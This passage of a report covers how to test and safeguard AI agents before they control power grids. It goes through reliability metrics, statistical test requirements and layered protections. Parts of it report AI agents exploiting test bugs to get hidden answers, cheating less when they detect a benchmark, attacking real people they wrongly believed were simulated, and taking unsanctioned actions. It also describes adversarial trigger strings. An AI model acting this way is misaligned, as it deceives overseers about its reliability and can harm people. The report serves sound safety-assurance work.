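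Other researchers report how often an agent succeeds on all of k attempts, written pass^k. If attempts are independent, this is the average of p^k over all tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, which rises with more attempts while pass^k falls. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of runs:

| | Agent A always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks | Agent B succeeds 60% of the time at every task |
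|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| At least one success in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Success on all five attempts | 60% | 8% |

Engineers can find the tasks that A always fails and stop assigning them to it, but they can't do the same for B, which could fail at any task. B is still the more useful agent if engineers can use a simulator to identify a good plan before anyone carries it out, because B will almost always produce one within five attempts. For an agent that acts directly on live equipment, success on every attempt matters more. Even with a 99% success rate per attempt, the chance of 100 successes in a row is 37%.

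Testing an erratic agent with only a few runs makes it look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time at every task should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same result by chance.

### A test of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data, and gave software tools a 20% chance of failing.

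They measured robustness as a ratio:

robustness = success rate under the changed conditions ÷ normal success rate

Results above 1 count as 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. This ratio is less informative for very reliable systems. An agent whose success rate falls from 99.9% to 99% scores 0.99, even though it fails ten times as often. A grid company should compare failure rates instead.

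To measure predictability, they asked each agent after every task how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A good score requires calibration, meaning that an agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. It also requires discrimination, which is being more confident when right than when wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an operator couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

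The researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Reliability rose moderately on customer-service tasks and barely at all on general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. This would be a problem when switching equipment, because the order often matters. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

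Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Calibration improved in newer models, but on τ-bench most models' confidence predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance. A rule that sends low-confidence decisions to a person would have caught few of their mistakes.

### Why safety stays out of the average

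For safety, the researchers checked whether agents broke rules such as those requiring them to verify a customer's identity or refund the right amount. The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks would therefore score 0.99. If it scored 0.8 on each of the other three measures, its average across all four would be 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an otherwise identical agent that never broke a rule. Because averaging makes so little distinction between the two, the researchers report safety separately and treat any decline as a hard constraint.

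Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to judge the violations, and they acknowledge this as a weakness. Grid companies could rely less on an AI judge, because a simulator can calculate whether an action would overload a line.

### Objections to the framework

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. Some might expect this problem to disappear as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

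Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that can try several routes may recover better from an unexpected obstacle. The researchers let users drop or reweight measures that don't suit their purpose. Control room operators would probably want an agent to offer different plans while they study a problem, but to take the same action every time the same emergency occurs.

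The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. Where possible, the researchers used the setting that makes a model's output least random, so agents may be less consistent in normal use.

Errors in a test also limit what it can measure. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found mistakes in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key. Measured accuracy rose significantly when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If even 1% of a test's answers are wrong, researchers have to check each failure by hand before they can use the test to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

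The researchers don't claim to measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. They argue that an office agent may encounter any website or instruction, so there is no fixed set of demands to test it on. A grid agent with a narrow job is closer to conventional equipment because its owner can list its permitted actions, estimate from old logs how often each kind of demand arises, and define failure by the effect on customers.

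### Task length at a given success rate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent on all the tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the human takes, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR publishes h as the 50% time horizon, along with an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. In METR's early data, each model attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

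The choice of success rate makes a large difference. METR's horizons for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve, so it can be extended to higher success rates:

| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
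| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extended curve |
| 99.9% | About 2 seconds | Extended curve |

The last two rows depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, which we have good reason to doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. A company therefore can't calculate an agent's failure rate on short tasks from the agent's time horizon and would have to measure it directly.

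Later models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible systematic errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

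In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned later in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models did worse on work that requires judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

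Cheating can also change the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. An agent told to clear overloads in a grid simulator could cheat by raising an overloaded line's limit in the data file, so the grader has to check that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change.

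### Results on real work

Agents often do worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an estimate based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. A frontier model's estimated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can grade. He acknowledges weaknesses in his comparison, which converts scores on a general capability index into task lengths and includes some internal tasks that may have been impossible.

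Agents' success rates also vary widely by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Of these tasks, checking a training run is probably the most like monitoring a grid, and the agents failed about one in five of those checks.

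The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) tested six models a month later for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

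These percentages measure how much of a marking scheme the models fulfilled, so they aren't failure rates. Hong also found that the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Those findings matter more for a control room, because an agent that behaved this way would be a poor judge of its own switching plan.

### Agents on grid tasks

Grid tasks are easier to check than graphic design because a physical simulation can test much of the answer. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) compared language models working alone with agents that use conventional grid software. They tested wind forecasting, electric-car charging schedules, power flow (calculating voltages and line loadings across a grid) and contingency diagnosis. In their design, the language model interprets the request and chooses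 a tool, the tool does the calculation, and a separate check compares the result with physical limits. If the result fails the check, the agent retries a limited number of times or reports that it has no valid answer.

The charging test compared each schedule with the best possible one, which an optimisation program calculated. The agent with access to that program matched the optimum. Language models working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much charging demand unmet. The immediate result of such an error would be drivers leaving without enough charge, which would inconvenience them but not threaten the grid.

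The contingency test matters more for security. The agent fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations of operating limits by 52.3%. Its failure rate was therefore 56%, although with so few cases the true rate could easily be 45% or 65%. Some cases may have had no complete solution with the controls available, so a fair assessment would need to include how many of them an optimisation program or an experienced engineer could repair.

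Whether those 22 failures would have mattered on a real grid depends on what the agent did next. If it reported that violations remained, an engineer could take over, provided there was time. If it presented a partial repair as complete, operators might run a grid that couldn't survive the next loss of a component. The total reduction in violations doesn't show how dangerous the remaining ones are, because one badly overloaded line can start a cascade, while ten voltages just outside their limits may do no damage. Rojas and colleagues warn that correct and incorrect numbers look equally convincing in a language model's answer, so an operator can't tell them apart without running the trusted software again.

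Other research systems work similarly. GridMind connects language models to programs that calculate optimal power flow and test contingencies, and Grid-Agent has one agent plan a correction and another test it in a simulation. According to Rojas and colleagues, such systems match or come close to conventional solvers on individual tasks, but they have no common test, so nobody can rank them. Al-Refai and colleagues found that agents in vehicles, computing centres and communication networks also lack a standard evaluation.

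To turn a grid benchmark into a failure rate, engineers have to sort the errors by their physical effect. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 voltage problems wrong. A simulator rejects 40 of its answers before they reach any equipment. Another eight pass the check but only switch on equipment that the grid didn't need. The last two leave the grid unable to withstand the next loss of equipment. The agent's error rate is 5%, but its rate of harmful wrong actions is 0.2%. If such problems arise 50 times a year, that means one harmful action every ten years on average. The 40 rejected answers still count as failures if the agent has no time to try again, because the voltage problem remains.

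### What control rooms tolerate now

Control rooms already depend on software that sometimes fails. An energy management system collects measurements, estimates the state of the grid, raises alarms and runs the contingency program. NERC's standards require transmission operators to assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. If a staffed control centre completely loses its ability to monitor or control the grid for 30 minutes or more, its owner must report the loss.

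These rules allow short gaps. If the contingency program misses one five-minute run, the previous result is usually still close to correct and the next run follows soon. The rules could similarly allow an occasional isolated error from an agent that only gave advice. But an agent that erred in 1% of five-minute intervals would be wrong for about 88 hours a year. If one bad measurement caused long streaks of errors, they would cross the 30-minute threshold many times. If each error opened a breaker, even one error could matter.

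The outage reports are a fair standard for how often an agent may stop working, since in both cases operators lose a tool. They don't measure how often the software gives a wrong answer while appearing to work, which can be more dangerous. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't realise for more than an hour. Several important lines tripped in the meantime, and the blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people. A grid company that wants to compare an agent with its present control room should therefore record how often each stops and how long each gives wrong information before anyone notices.

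## How much testing a failure-rate target requires

A grid company can check an AI agent against a failure limit by running it many times and counting the failures. The stricter the limit, the more trials the company needs. Even an agent that succeeds in all of 1,000 trials could still have a true failure rate of one in 400.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that reasonably fits a perfect record, engineers look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

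(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate could be anywhere between zero and that bound. For an agent that runs continuously, n is the number of hours tested, and the bound is a rate per hour.

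| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one agent | With 100 copies in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion (aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

The same rule applies to yearly limits. To show that an agent takes no more than one harmful action in ten years, a company needs 30 failure-free years at one site or one failure-free year at 30 similar sites.

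Each failure makes the test longer, because the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. The company should decide in advance how many failures it will accept. If it keeps extending the test until the agent passes, it will approve too many bad agents.

Agents that meet the limit can also fail the test. An agent that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either an agent that fails far less often than the limit allows or a longer test that permits a few failures.

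### Why testing can't show very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The computer would average 10 billion hours between failures, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years to see one failure.

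Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to check whether developers could shorten the testing by fixing each bug they find and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would need to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

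*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

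Standards have not resolved the difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at level 4, its strictest level, but concedes elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines took a simpler approach and let nobody claim that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence.

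### Fast simulation

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. They saw little use for it in flight control, where a computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but it fits some grid agents well. An agent that faces 12 overloads a year would need 2,500 years of service to face 30,000. If a simulator can run and grade one overload per minute, a single computer can test the agent on 30,000 overloads in three weeks.

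Computing power has grown so much that the number of trials may no longer be the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and accept that cheap computers make very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each answer is right, can be trusted.

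Even a small doubt about the simulator can outweigh billions of successful trials. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it leaves out a situation that would make the agent fail once every 1,000 hours. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one failure per 100,000 hours, to the expected failure rate. That is 10,000 times a limit of one failure per billion hours, and more runs on the same simulator will not reduce it.

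A simulator built from Spain's grid rules, for example, would have left out the wrong protection settings that contributed to the 2025 blackout. An agent could have passed every test on that simulator and then had to operate a grid that behaved differently.

### Prior evidence

Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them start with a stated degree of belief and update it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what happens if they start with no useful belief at all:

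probability of running another t hours without failure = hours already run without failure ÷ (hours already run without failure + t)

An agent that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion hours. Starting with a stronger belief that the agent is reliable shortens the test, but much of the final confidence then comes from that belief.

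Conservative Bayesian methods ask engineers for only a partial belief and assume the worst about the rest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give a formal basis for claims of this kind. Suppose an expert has confidence c that an agent's failure rate is at most a, and the limit is a higher rate, b. In the worst case the rate is exactly a if the expert is right and just above b if not. After n failure-free hours:

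confidence that the agent meets the limit = c × e^(−an) ÷ (c × e^(−an) + (1 − c) × e^(−bn))

With a limit of 1 in 10,000 per hour and an expert who believes that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, this gives:

| Expert's confidence before the test | Failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The expert who starts at 90% needs one year of testing instead of more than three. The expert who starts at 95% needs none, so it matters where the starting figure comes from. It could come from the developer's record. If eight earlier agents had all met the target, and nothing else were known, a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use would give the next one a 9/10 chance of meeting it. But the eight have to be similar to the new agent, and showing that even one of them failed less than once in 100,000 hours would take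 300,000 hours of operation without a failure.

Even if evaluators are already 90% confident that the failure rate is ten times lower than a limit of one in a billion, they still need about 830 million hours of testing.

### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can also run their trials in dangerous situations instead of waiting for those situations to occur. They then weight the failure probability in each situation by that situation's share of all demands.

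Suppose one demand in 10,000 arrives when two lines are out and a data feed is stale. If the agent handles 300 such cases without failing, its failure probability there is at most about 1%, so this situation adds no more than one failure per million demands. Testers would have needed 3 million random trials to encounter it 300 times.

The method works only if the testers know which kinds of demands cause failures. The failure rate on the other 9,999 demands in 10,000 also needs a bound, so the testers must either run 3 million ordinary trials or assume that the agent handles those demands safely. Engineers can often justify such an assumption for a bridge or a turbine, because more load means more risk. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events and may have no comparable measure of stress. A language model that handles a double line outage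 correctly might misread an ordinary request because of an unusual abbreviation.

Pan and colleagues still recommend this kind of accelerated testing for AI, under conditions that include corrupted memory, faulty tools and misleading documents. They want the tests to show how an agent's performance degrades and whether people or software detect the problem and recover. Those results are useful even when nobody can convert them into a failure rate.

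### Proof and staged deployment

A mathematical proof can replace testing for small parts of a system. Engineers can't currently prove that a large learned model will always choose sensibly, but they may be able to prove that a short program between the agent and the batteries never passes on a change of more than 100 megawatts a minute. Johnson and Butler stress in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only for systems designed with it in mind. A proof also covers a description of the system rather than the system itself. If the program reads a battery's capacity from a wrong database entry, the limit fails even though the proof is valid. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that although proof tools had improved, nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

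Staged deployment accepts that the evidence is weak at first and limits the damage accordingly. If a company sets a yearly budget for expected unserved energy, the rule of three gives:

largest permitted harm per failure = yearly budget × failure-free years ÷ 3

With a budget of 100 megawatt-hours of lost supply a year, an agent with three failure-free years could control equipment whose worst failure would deprive customers of 100 megawatt-hours. After 30 failure-free years combined across several sites, the limit rises to 1,000 megawatt-hours. An agent with no record can't control any equipment, so it has to start in shadow mode, where it receives live data and records what it would have done without sending any commands.

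This assumes that performance at a small scale predicts performance at a larger one. An agent in shadow mode never deals with the effects of its own actions, and one that controls a single battery can't overload a major line. Littlewood and Strigini add that setting a looser target early in a system's life is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that companies shouldn't disguise it as a technical finding.

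### Changing conditions and new versions

All these methods assume that the trials resemble the agent's future work. A grid that adds several large data centres may behave differently from the one in the tests. Failures can also cluster, in which case 30,000 hours of operation provide less information than 30,000 independent trials. Pan and colleagues found clustering in records of self-driving cars in California, where companies report each time a test car leaves autonomous mode. Pony AI's monthly counts varied about three times as much as counts of independent events would. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but after the researchers allowed for clustering, they could no longer distinguish the improvement from chance.

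Updates cause a larger problem. If a developer replaces the model every four months, each version runs for about 2,920 hours at one site. Even with no failures, the company can show only that the rate is below about one in 970 per hour, or nine failures a year. Pooling data from 50 sites lowers the bound to about one in 49,000 per hour, provided they all use the agent in the same way.

A company might want to carry over evidence from the previous version, since most updates are meant as improvements. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, so only a long run without failures can show that it didn't. There is a cheaper partial answer. The new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the two act differently, so:

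new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases in which the versions act differently

Engineers can measure that share on recorded grid data without knowing the right answers, but they then have to examine each difference by hand. A retrained model could easily differ from the old version in 5% of cases, and the old evidence would then be nearly worthless until someone showed that those differences were harmless.

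The company also has to know that an update happened. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the utility consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can change the model behind an approved product without going through the utility's approval process. An employee can also bypass that process by connecting the tool to a new data source. Either change could invalidate years of test results without anyone noticing.

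### Agents that recognise a test

A relay works the same way whether or not someone is testing it, but an AI agent may not. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often recognise a test and guess its purpose, and occasionally change their behaviour in response. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, so a change in behaviour after testing could also be harder to notice.

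Anthropic examined the internals of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

In an informal experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate hardly changed, at 57% without the line and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

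Models can also fail more often in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. A false explanation moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

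Conversely, a model can mistake real events for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A control-room agent that mistook the live grid for a training exercise might take risks its operators had never seen in testing.

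More trials don't correct for any of this, because they only give a more precise measure of the agent's behaviour in tests. Companies can reduce the gap between that and its behaviour in service by testing on replayed operating data and comparing test results with logs from real use. OpenAI has begun to do this, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring of deployed models alongside fixed tests. The problem is probably smaller for an agent that reads only voltages and power flows than for one that reads instructions and emails, since numbers give it fewer clues that it is being tested.

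### Attacks and deliberate misbehaviour

A failure rate describes how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Suppose a string of text in an outage request would cause an agent to open the wrong breaker, but would appear by chance in only one in a billion requests. The agent would look almost perfect in ordinary testing, but an attacker who discovers the string can use it every time, at every site with the same agent, and when an outage would do the most harm, such as the coldest evening of the year.

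The yearly rate then depends on how many people want to attack and what they know, both of which change over time. One successful attack may also lead to many more attempts. Multiplying the agent's failure rate by the chance that the grid is under stress would badly understate the risk, because an attacker can wait until the grid is under stress.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that deliberately acts against its instructions. It could behave well for 30,000 hours and then misbehave when it has more authority or less supervision. Ampyx Cyber reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of AISI's cyber tests. That rate is specific to those models, tools and tasks, and nobody can convert it into a yearly rate for a control room.

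For these risks, companies need adversarial testing, in which skilled people try to make the agent do harm. If a team finds no weakness in three months, one may still exist, so the company should report the team's skill, time and access along with the result. The company should also assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit what a compromised agent can do.

### Test programmes for grid AI

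Published tests of grid agents are still far too small to support strict limits on failure rates. The contingency test by Rojas and colleagues had 39 cases. Even if the agent had repaired all of them, the rule of three would have put its failure rate only below about 8%.

National laboratories could run much larger tests. Idaho National Laboratory has a test programme for grid AI called TAIGR, and Sandia already tests its voltage controller on real equipment. Tests on real equipment reveal faults that simulation would miss, but they run in real time, so one test bench would need 3.4 years to reach 30,000 hours. A sensible plan would be to run most trials in fast simulation and use real equipment to check that the simulator is accurate.

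Grid companies could use such results as evidence of an agent's failure rate only if the laboratory published the number of trials, how it chose them, what it counted as a failure and which version of the agent it tested. A demonstration that an agent kept voltages within limits for an afternoon does not give them any of this information.

### Which limits testing can reach

| Limit | What testing can show |
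|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 realistic cases are enough, and a company can repeat them for every new version |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 cases, feasible on a fast simulator that engineers have checked against real events |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours, feasible in simulation or by pooling many sites, if the version stays the same |
| 1 in 1 million hours | Feasible only in simulation, where doubts about the simulator will probably exceed the limit |
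| 1 in 1 billion hours | Out of reach |

These rows apply to accidental failures. Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all software, because the evidence differs between systems. Testers can make a stronger reliability claim about a small program with one job than about a general agent with 50 tools.

If a company's risk analysis requires an agent to fail less than once in a million hours, the company can change the system around the agent so that the agent can safely fail more often. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, starts from the same problem, that testing can't bound the rate of unsafe failures tightly enough for systems such as avionics. Suppose customers can tolerate one harmful event per million hours, and tests show that the agent issues a harmful command at most once in 10,000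 hours. Something else then has to stop 99 of every 100 harmful commands, and the company needs separate evidence that it will.

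## Human review, automatic checks and fallback control

A grid company whose AI agent issues one harmful command per 10,000 hours could reduce harmful events to one per million hours by using two safeguards that each miss one such command in ten, provided the safeguards fail independently. Chemical engineers have used this arithmetic since the 1990s and have learned that safeguards often share a weakness or fail more than their ratings suggest.

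### Layer-of-protection analysis

Their method, layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), multiplies the rate of wrong actions by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop one:

harmful events per year = wrong actions per year × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ …

One harmful command per 10,000 hours is 0.876 a year. If two safeguards each had a 0.1 probability of failing, independently of each other, customers would suffer 0.00876 harmful events a year, or one in 114 years. The U.S. Department of Energy describes safeguards by the inverse of this probability, the risk reduction factor, which would be 10 for each safeguard here.

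Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards are independent of each other and of whatever caused the wrong action. Otherwise, P₂ must be the probability that the second safeguard fails on commands the first has missed. This is often higher than the second safeguard's failure rate across all wrong commands, because the first safeguard stops the obvious mistakes.

Bridges and Dowell helped originate layer of protection analysis (LOPA), and their 2026 paper with Massello, *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, sets strict rules for crediting a safeguard with reducing risk. Two control loops count separately only if they have different sensors, processors and final devices, such as valves. A company must also test each safeguard and keep records that support the failure probability it claims.

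Several companies found that pressure relief valves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. But about 1% to 4% of the time, workers had left a nearby isolation valve closed, which disables the relief valve, despite tags meant to keep it open. Human error could therefore matter more than hardware failures.

A safeguard may also work perfectly and still miss commands that it was never designed to catch:

probability of missing a harmful command = 1 − (share it is designed to catch × probability that it works)

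### Limits on permitted commands

The fastest safeguard is a short program or device that rejects any command outside fixed limits on which equipment it can change, by how much and how fast. It acts in milliseconds and needs no model of the grid. The limits also cap the damage one command can do.

A limiter can't catch a harmful command that falls within its limits, such as charging batteries just before the evening peak. Suppose 60% of an agent's harmful commands break a limit, and the limiter fails to block one in 1,000 of those. It then misses 1 − 0.6 × 0.999, or about 40%, of all harmful commands. A company that used the hardware's 0.1% failure rate as the share missed would understate that share by a factor of about 400.

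Maintenance can also weaken this protection. If technicians leave the limiter bypassed for one week a year, it is unavailable about 2% of the time, which is 20 times its rated failure probability.

### Physics checks before execution

A physics check simulates the proposed action and rejects it if a line would overload or a voltage would leave its range. It can test the action itself almost immediately, but rerunning the full N-1 test afterwards can take a minute or two. That is fast enough for planned switching but too slow for battery commands sent every four seconds.

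A power-flow calculation shows where the grid would settle, so it can miss oscillations or voltage swings on the way there. It also can't detect equipment that behaves differently from the model, as the Spanish plants with wrong protection settings did. There is no standard figure for how much such a check reduces risk, so a company has to measure how often the check misses harmful actions, including those that look safe only because the model is wrong.

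An automatic check is more likely to let a harmful plan through if the agent can try again after each rejection. Suppose the check misses 5% of harmful plans and the agent submits up to ten of them, stopping if one passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company should limit the number of attempts and pass the case to an operator once the agent reaches the limit.

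### Data shared by the agent and its checks

Suppose a crew has disconnected a power line, but the control room's database still lists it as in service. The agent plans to send power over that line, and a physics check using the same database finds ample spare capacity. The check's calculation is correct, but its data about the grid is wrong. Xia (2026) argues in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that agreement between an agent and a check provides no independent assurance if both rely on the same corrupted data.

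When an automatic check and a human reviewer rely on the same bad data, together they can miss far more harmful commands than tests with correct data would suggest. Suppose bad data cause half of an agent's harmful commands. A physics check misses all of these and 10% of the rest, so its overall miss rate is 55%. Adding a human reviewer who uses the same data and performs equally well lowers the combined miss rate only to 50.5%. A company that had tested both with correct data would have expected 1%, the product of their 10% miss rates.

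Separate software doesn't solve this, because the check still needs some measurements that reach it by another route, such as a meter the agent doesn't use or a call to the crew at the substation. Even a few help if they cover the equipment the action would affect. But they cost money, and they sometimes disagree with the main data for harmless reasons, which leads to false rejections.

### How much credit a human response earns

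*LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) explains how much risk reduction layer of protection analysis (LOPA) credits to a trained operator who responds to an alarm. The operator must have enough time to notice the problem, diagnose it and complete the response.

| Time available | Usual probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Over 40 minutes | 0.01, but only after a detailed human reliability analysis and with more reliable alarms and controls |
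| At least 20 minutes | 0.1 |
| 5 to 20 minutes | 0.1 at some companies, if the whole response takes place in the control room |
| Seconds | No credit |

Human reliability analysis estimates error rates from the task and the working conditions. A nuclear industry handbook gives the chance of skipping a step as 0.1% with a short checklist that workers use correctly, 1% in a long procedure without a checklist, and 5% when workers don't use the written procedure. These figures assume good conditions. Fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20, so the 1% could become 20%.

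A second reviewer from the same shift earns no extra credit. LOPA lets a company count each work group only once per accident scenario, because colleagues trust one another and see events the same way. The shift also earns no credit for catching a wrong action if one of its members caused it, for example by giving the agent a mistaken instruction.

### Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

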